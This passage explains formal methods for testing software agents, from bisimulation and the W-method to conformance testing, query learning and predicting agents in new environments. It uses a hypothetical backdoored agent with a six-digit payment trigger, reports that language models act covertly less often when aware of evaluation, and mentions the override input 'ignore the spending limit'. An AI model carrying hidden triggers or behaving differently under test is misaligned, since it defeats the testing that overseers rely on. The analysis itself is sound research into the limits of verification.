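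Bloom, Istrail and Meyer (2003), in *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced*, prove that this obstacle is not specific to CCS. They consider all operators whose rules have a general form called GSOS, which covers the operators of CCS and also allows operators that copy a process or react to what it cannot do. Replacing Late with Either never changes the traces of a system built from such operators. Observers of this kind can distinguish processes only up to ready simulation, a coarser relation than bisimilarity, and Bloom and colleagues argue that bisimilarity makes too many distinctions. Their proof assumes that there are no hidden steps, though preliminary work suggested to them that the conclusion also holds when there are. Abramsky (1987) had independently formalised tests that do capture bisimilarity. Bloom and colleagues infer from their result that Abramsky's tests must go beyond what well-structured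 rules can define.

Testers of software have some of these powers, because software is easier to copy and restart than most machines.

| Power | Difference it can reveal | Does a tester of a software agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing each action | Different traces | Yes, if the agent's tool calls pass through the tester's system |
| Blocking actions and seeing the agent stop | Open and Committed | Yes, with a timeout to decide that it has stopped |
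| Seeing which actions are possible | Different options after the same trace | Only if the agent's interface lists them |
| Copying the agent mid-run | Early and Late | Yes, if the tester can save the agent's whole state |
| Exploring every outcome | Late and Either | Only if the tester controls every source of chance and there are few outcomes |

A program's nondeterministic choices can depend on the random seed, the order in which its threads run, and the timing of replies from other systems. A tester who runs the agent on their own computer can control much of this. If the agent runs on someone else's server, the tester can often resend the same conversation, but this recreates the agent's state only if the agent remembers nothing else. If the agent makes payments, the tester also needs a simulated bank, because copying the agent doesn't copy the account it has already paid from.

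A tester needs none of these extra powers if the agent and its specification are both deterministic, because trace equivalence and strong bisimilarity then coincide. Trace equivalence over observable actions also coincides with weak bisimilarity if, in each system, all states reachable by the same sequence of observable actions are weakly bisimilar. An engineer can make many agents deterministic by fixing the seed and the tools' replies, but the result then covers only that seed and those replies. There are still too many traces to test them all.

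### How many tests are enough

Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given the same results. The other machine can match the first for as long as the experiment lasts and then behave differently. So a finite set of tests can establish equivalence only under an assumption that rules such machines out, usually a limit on the agent's number of states.

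We can define the number of states an agent needs without looking inside it. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* models an agent as a Mealy machine, which has finitely many states and answers each input with one output. Two input histories are equivalent if the agent would respond identically to every continuation. The agent needs one state for each class of equivalent histories. As with strong bisimilarity, memory that never affects an action makes no difference.

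Some simple rules need infinitely many states. An example from the same work, adapted to payments, is an agent that misbehaves whenever the number of requests so far is a perfect square. The gaps between squares keep growing, so the agent has to keep an exact count, and any finite limit on the number of states would be too low.

Tsun Chow's W-method, published in 1978, gives a complete set of tests for a deterministic agent when a limit is known. Suppose the specification has n states, no two of them equivalent, and the agent has at most k more. Each test starts from a reset and consists of three parts:

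1. a sequence that leads to some state of the specification, usually followed by one more input, so that the tests together exercise every transition;
2. any sequence of up to k further inputs, to reach states that the specification lacks;
3. a sequence from a set W, chosen so that the replies to the sequences in W tell any two states of the specification apart.

If the agent passes all these tests, it is equivalent to the specification. With q possible inputs, there are about n · |W| · qᵏ⁺¹ tests. Each extra state the agent might have multiplies this number by q.

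### A trigger of six digits

Suppose an agent receives one digit at a time and should answer "ok" to each. The specification has one state. The agent follows it, except that when the last six digits are 407192, it sends a payment to a stranger. The agent needs six states to track how many digits of the code it has seen, from zero to five.

The W-method with n = 1, k = 5 and q = 10 requires 10⁶ tests, one for each six-digit sequence. The third part of each test, which tells specification states apart, is empty because the specification has only one state. No method can omit any of these sequences, because for each one there is a six-state agent that misbehaves only on that code. Tests of five digits or fewer cannot trigger the misbehaviour, and ten thousand random six-digit tests have about a 1% chance of finding the code.

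Because the agent reacts to the last six digits wherever they occur, the tester can try every possible code in a single session of 1,000,005 digits. If the code worked only at the start of a session, the tester would need a separate session for each possible code.

A million tests is feasible for a fast program. But a language model reads text in units called tokens, and with 100,000 different tokens there are 10³⁰ six-token sequences. The state limit is just as unrealistic for such agents. An agent that keeps one kilobyte of notes could have 2⁸¹⁹² states, and the W-method is useless with a limit close to that. A smaller limit may be correct, but the engineer needs a reason to believe it, and passing tests is not such a reason.

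### Conformance testing

Input-output conformance testing, which Jan Tretmans developed in the 1990s, does without a limit on states and promises less. The tester controls the inputs and the agent controls the outputs. The specification may leave several outputs open. It may also permit silence, meaning that the agent produces nothing until the next input. The agent conforms if, after every trace σ of the specification (with silences recorded as part of the trace), it satisfies

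out(agent after σ) ⊆ out(specification after σ)

where "out" is the set of possible outputs, including silence. This is a form of refinement, but an agent that does nothing after a request fails unless the specification permits silence there.

The method generates tests from the specification automatically. The tests are sound, meaning that any agent that fails one does not conform to the specification. The full set is also exhaustive, meaning that every nonconforming agent can fail at least one test. This set is usually infinite, so passing finitely many tests does not prove that the agent would pass the rest. Soundness and exhaustiveness both assume that the agent behaves like a transition system that accepts every input in every state. If the agent chooses at random, the tester must also assume that repeating a test often enough will produce every possible response.

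Testers again have to use a timeout to recognise silence. The definition also covers only the traces of the specification, so if nobody specified what should happen after the input "ignore the spending limit", the agent can do anything after that input and still conform.

### Learning a model from queries

If there is no model of the agent, a tester can try to build one from the agent's responses and then apply the checks from earlier sections. Dana Angluin published the standard algorithm in 1987, and later versions handle Mealy machines. The learner makes two kinds of query. In an output query, it resets the agent, sends a sequence of inputs and records the replies. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete model and receives either confirmation that the model is correct or a sequence on which the model and the agent differ.

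The learner assigns two histories to the same state as long as every continuation it has tried gives the same replies after both. Each counterexample makes it add at least one state, so for a deterministic agent with n states, it finds the smallest correct model after fewer than n counterexamples. The number of output queries grows polynomially with n and the length of the counterexamples.

This guarantee depends on somebody answering the equivalence queries. With the six-digit trigger, the learner tries each digit once, gets "ok" every time and proposes a model with one state. A counterexample containing 407192 would soon lead it to the right model, but finding that counterexample is the original problem. A tester who uses the W-method to look for one must again assume a limit on the number of states and run the million tests.

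Angluin also considered replacing equivalence queries with random samples. The learned model is then, with high probability, wrong on only a small fraction of sequences drawn from the same distribution. On random six-digit sequences, the one-state model is wrong only once in a million. But someone who knows the code does not choose digits at random, so the low error rate gives no protection against that person.

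A learned model can still help find faults. If the model violates the specification, the tester can replay the offending sequence on the agent to see whether the fault is real. If the specification contains open choices, the tester may prefer to use testing equivalence to compare it with the model. *Testing Equivalence as a Bisimulation Equivalence* shows how bisimulation algorithms can compute the testing relations between finite transition systems.

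### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that language models took covert actions less often when they were aware of being evaluated. This breaks the assumption that an agent responds to a test as it would to the same request in real use. Being tested is then an input that the specification does not mention, and real use is a new environment.

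Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what observations of an agent in one environment imply about its decisions in another. They make no assumption about how the agent computes its decisions, but they assume that it acts as if it had a causal model of the world and always chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. They also assume that the model is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the observed environment. The observer knows the agent's utility and has data on every decision in that environment.

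In one example, a medical agent chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Among patients in general, 40% have a certain blood-pressure reading. Treatment 1 helps all of these patients, and treatment 0 helps half of them. The agent will now treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone this reading. Which treatment will it choose?

The data do not determine this. The group that already had the reading contributes 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to treatment 1's average advantage over all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once they have the reading, so the agent may believe anything about them. In its model, treatment 1's overall advantage can therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Two agents could behave identically in the first environment and choose different treatments in the second.

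An observer can rule out a decision if another decision is better in every model that fits the data. If 80% of patients had already had the reading, with the same success rates, the advantage of treatment 1 would have been between 0.2 and 0.6, so the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range.

Weaker assumptions widen the range of possible advantages for treatment 1. If the agent's beliefs about the observed environment can be slightly wrong, which Bellot and colleagues define as up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), the lowest possible advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If instead the agent pursues a goal of its own that agrees with the observed utility at least 90% of the time when that utility is high, the lower bound is −0.64. Without any assumption about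 how the agent's goal relates to the observed utility, the data give no information about its choice.

Some of the agent's beliefs stay hidden even in the environment where people observed it. Under a common definition, a decision is fair if the patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group. The values for the agent's believed difference in outcome that are consistent with its behaviour always form an interval of width 1 that includes zero. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that the agent believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is nearly fair.

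In the worst case, the agent knows that part of the environment has changed, and the observer knows which part but not how. The observer then cannot rule out any decision, however much data there is from before the change. Knowing how the inputs are distributed in the new environment can help, but in the medical example, the method still cannot rule out either treatment when 90% of the new patients have the reading.
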